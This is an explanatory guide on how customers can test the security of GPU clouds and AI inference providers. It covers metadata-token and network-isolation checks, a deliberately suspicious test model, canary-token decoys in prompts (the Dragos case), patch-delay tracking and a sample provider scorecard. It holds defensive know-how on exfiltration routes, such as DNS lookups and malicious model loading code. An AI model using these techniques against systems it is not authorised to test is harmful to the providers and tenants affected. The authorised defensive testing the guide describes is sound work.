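*Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and found only one he would trust with customers' workloads. This is one buyer's judgement, without published tests, but it is similar to SemiAnalysis's findings, and together they are enough reason for a customer to run its own tests.

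### Tests inside the customer's own deployment

The customer should first get written permission stating which accounts, addresses and dates the test covers. AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle publish rules for this kind of research, while a smaller provider may have to agree on them case by case. Every target should belong to the customer. If another tenant's data appears, the tester should stop, record how it happened and report it, as Nanos and colleagues did when the 532 entries appeared.

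| Test | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's container, ask the metadata service for a token, and look for keys in settings and mounted files | No token, or one that reads only this model's files | A token for the whole machine, a service agent or another project |
| Try to reach a server that the team owns on the internet, and a second deployment of its own | Both attempts fail and appear in the logs | Either connects, or a lookup of the server's name gets out |
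| List the machines visible on the GPU network | Only the customer's own | Any other machine's name |
| Compare the driver, toolkit and engine versions with their makers' latest security bulletins | Every machine has the fixed versions | An old version, or different versions on machines that should match |
| Load a harmless test model that behaves suspiciously | The admission check refuses it, or the machine blocks its actions and raises an alert | It succeeds, or fails without anyone noticing |
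| Open the logs and dashboards from two accounts that the customer owns | Each account sees only its own data | One account's data appears in the other |

The credential test comes first because attackers look for credentials. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders harvested credentials. If the test returns an unexpected token, the tester should note which identity it names and delete it without using it, because using it could mean reading someone else's files.

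A blocked connection proves little if the test program was broken, so the tester should also try an approved destination, which ought to work. Name lookups need a separate check, because a machine that can't open an outside connection may still be able to send small amounts of data in the names it looks up.

SemiAnalysis offers a free command-line tool that checks a machine's software versions against current security bulletins. It includes a harmless form of the NVIDIAScape attack that only leaves a marker if it succeeds. The customer should run such checks in every environment it uses. At Azure, for example, Nanos and colleagues found a container toolkit that was recent enough but an NVIDIA driver older than the minimum version.

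The test model needs loading code that writes a marker file, opens a decoy password file and tries to contact the team's own server. The customer should submit the model twice, first through the normal admission check and then after asking the provider to waive it, because a refusal at the check would leave the machine behind it untested. The customer should also measure how long the alert takes to reach someone, since a log entry read a week later would not have stopped a theft.

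### Decoy credentials for services that run no customer code

Most of these tests are impossible on a pay-per-token API, where the customer can only send prompts. The customer can still find out whether someone reads those prompts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the security company Dragos put decoys called canary tokens into two million prompts to widely used AI services. The decoys included a unique web address and fake AWS keys for an empty account (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). When somebody used a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from.

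The decoys exposed break-ins at three inference providers. The earliest dated from mid-July, but none of the providers knew until Dragos told them, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. Some prompts had also gone to companies that should never have received them, even when the request asked for zero data retention. In response, OpenRouter dropped three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

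A customer can copy this on a small scale by creating a different decoy for each provider and adding them to invented documents. A visit to a decoy web address is a weak warning, since an automatic safety filter might open links. An attempt to log in with a decoy key is much more serious. The expected result is that nobody ever uses a decoy, but this is weaker evidence than either event, because a thief may copy thousands of prompts and never try the keys.

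### Tracking patch delay

For each serious flaw in the driver, toolkit, engine or host, the customer should record when the maker released a fix, when the provider offered it and when all the customer's own machines had it. For the 2026 toolkit flaw, for example, AWS published its advisory 19 days after NVIDIA's notice. A customer whose last machine received the update a week after that would record a delay of 26 days.

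The longest patching delay matters more than the average, since an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. The customer depends on the provider for host patch dates, because a guest usually can't see its host's kernel version.

Only a handful of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested tracked security bulletins automatically. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. A provider on a monthly cycle installs a fix about 15 days after its release on average, and up to a month after. A buyer should ask what the provider does between patch days, and whether it belongs to NVIDIA's programme for telling cloud companies about flaws before publication. Members can have an update ready on the day a flaw becomes public.

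### Questions after a cross-tenant flaw

When a provider discloses a flaw that let one tenant reach another, its first notice often leaves out what a customer most needs to know. The customer should ask:

- Did our deployment use the affected component, and between which dates?
- How far back do your logs go? "No evidence of misuse" means little if the flaw is a year old and the logs cover 30 days.
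- Could an intruder have changed data as well as read it? If so, we need to review any code or commands that we took from the model's answers.
- Which credentials should we replace, including any that appeared in prompts or logs?
- Did the same flaw affect companies that you pass our requests to?
- Who tested the fix, and did they repeat the original attack?

NEAR AI's report answers several of these questions. It names the vulnerable engine, states that the intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users and could have watched live requests, and lists which stored data showed no sign of access. Microsoft's one-sentence records of its 2026 flaws answer almost none of these questions.

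The question about other companies matters even to customers who have never dealt with the provider at fault. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a second security incident at Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion, an office application that used its service. After a second incident, a customer should also ask whether the first repair addressed the same cause. Customers shouldn't wait for a public notice, because OpenRouter says that some of the providers in the Dragos case have not published one.

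### A completed scorecard

Suppose the firm with the complaint records can no longer spare anyone to patch its engine. It chooses a replacement model that loads from safetensors without custom code, and considers a managed endpoint from Northmoor, an invented GPU cloud. Northmoor offers a virtual machine with its own engine and a whole GPU, a compliance certificate, an outside review of its design and a contract that promises security fixes within 14 days, but it has no bug bounty. With Northmoor's permission, the firm spends eight weeks testing the endpoint with invented complaints.

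| Route to harm | What the firm found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the artifact | The scan missed the test model. The machine blocked its connection and raised an alert in six minutes, but name lookups got out. The only token could read just the firm's own model files. | Conditional pass: Northmoor must block outside name lookups first |
| A flaw in the inference engine | No other customer shares the engine, and nobody used any of 200 decoy keys. Northmoor's last three engine fixes took 9, 12 and 31 days. | Fail: one delay was more than twice the contract's limit |
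| An output that a person or program relies on | Staff compared 100 summaries with the complaints. Six left out an important fact. | Outside Northmoor's control: usable only if staff read the original before deciding a case |
| An output that is executed | The summariser has no tools, and Northmoor has turned off the engine's tool-call parser. | Pass, until the firm adds a tool |

The firm shouldn't average these verdicts, because an intruder would choose the weakest route. It should keep real complaints off Northmoor's service until the name lookups fail in a repeat test, Northmoor explains the 31-day delay, and Northmoor delivers its next engine fixes on time. The firm also has to budget for its staff's reading time, whichever provider it chooses.
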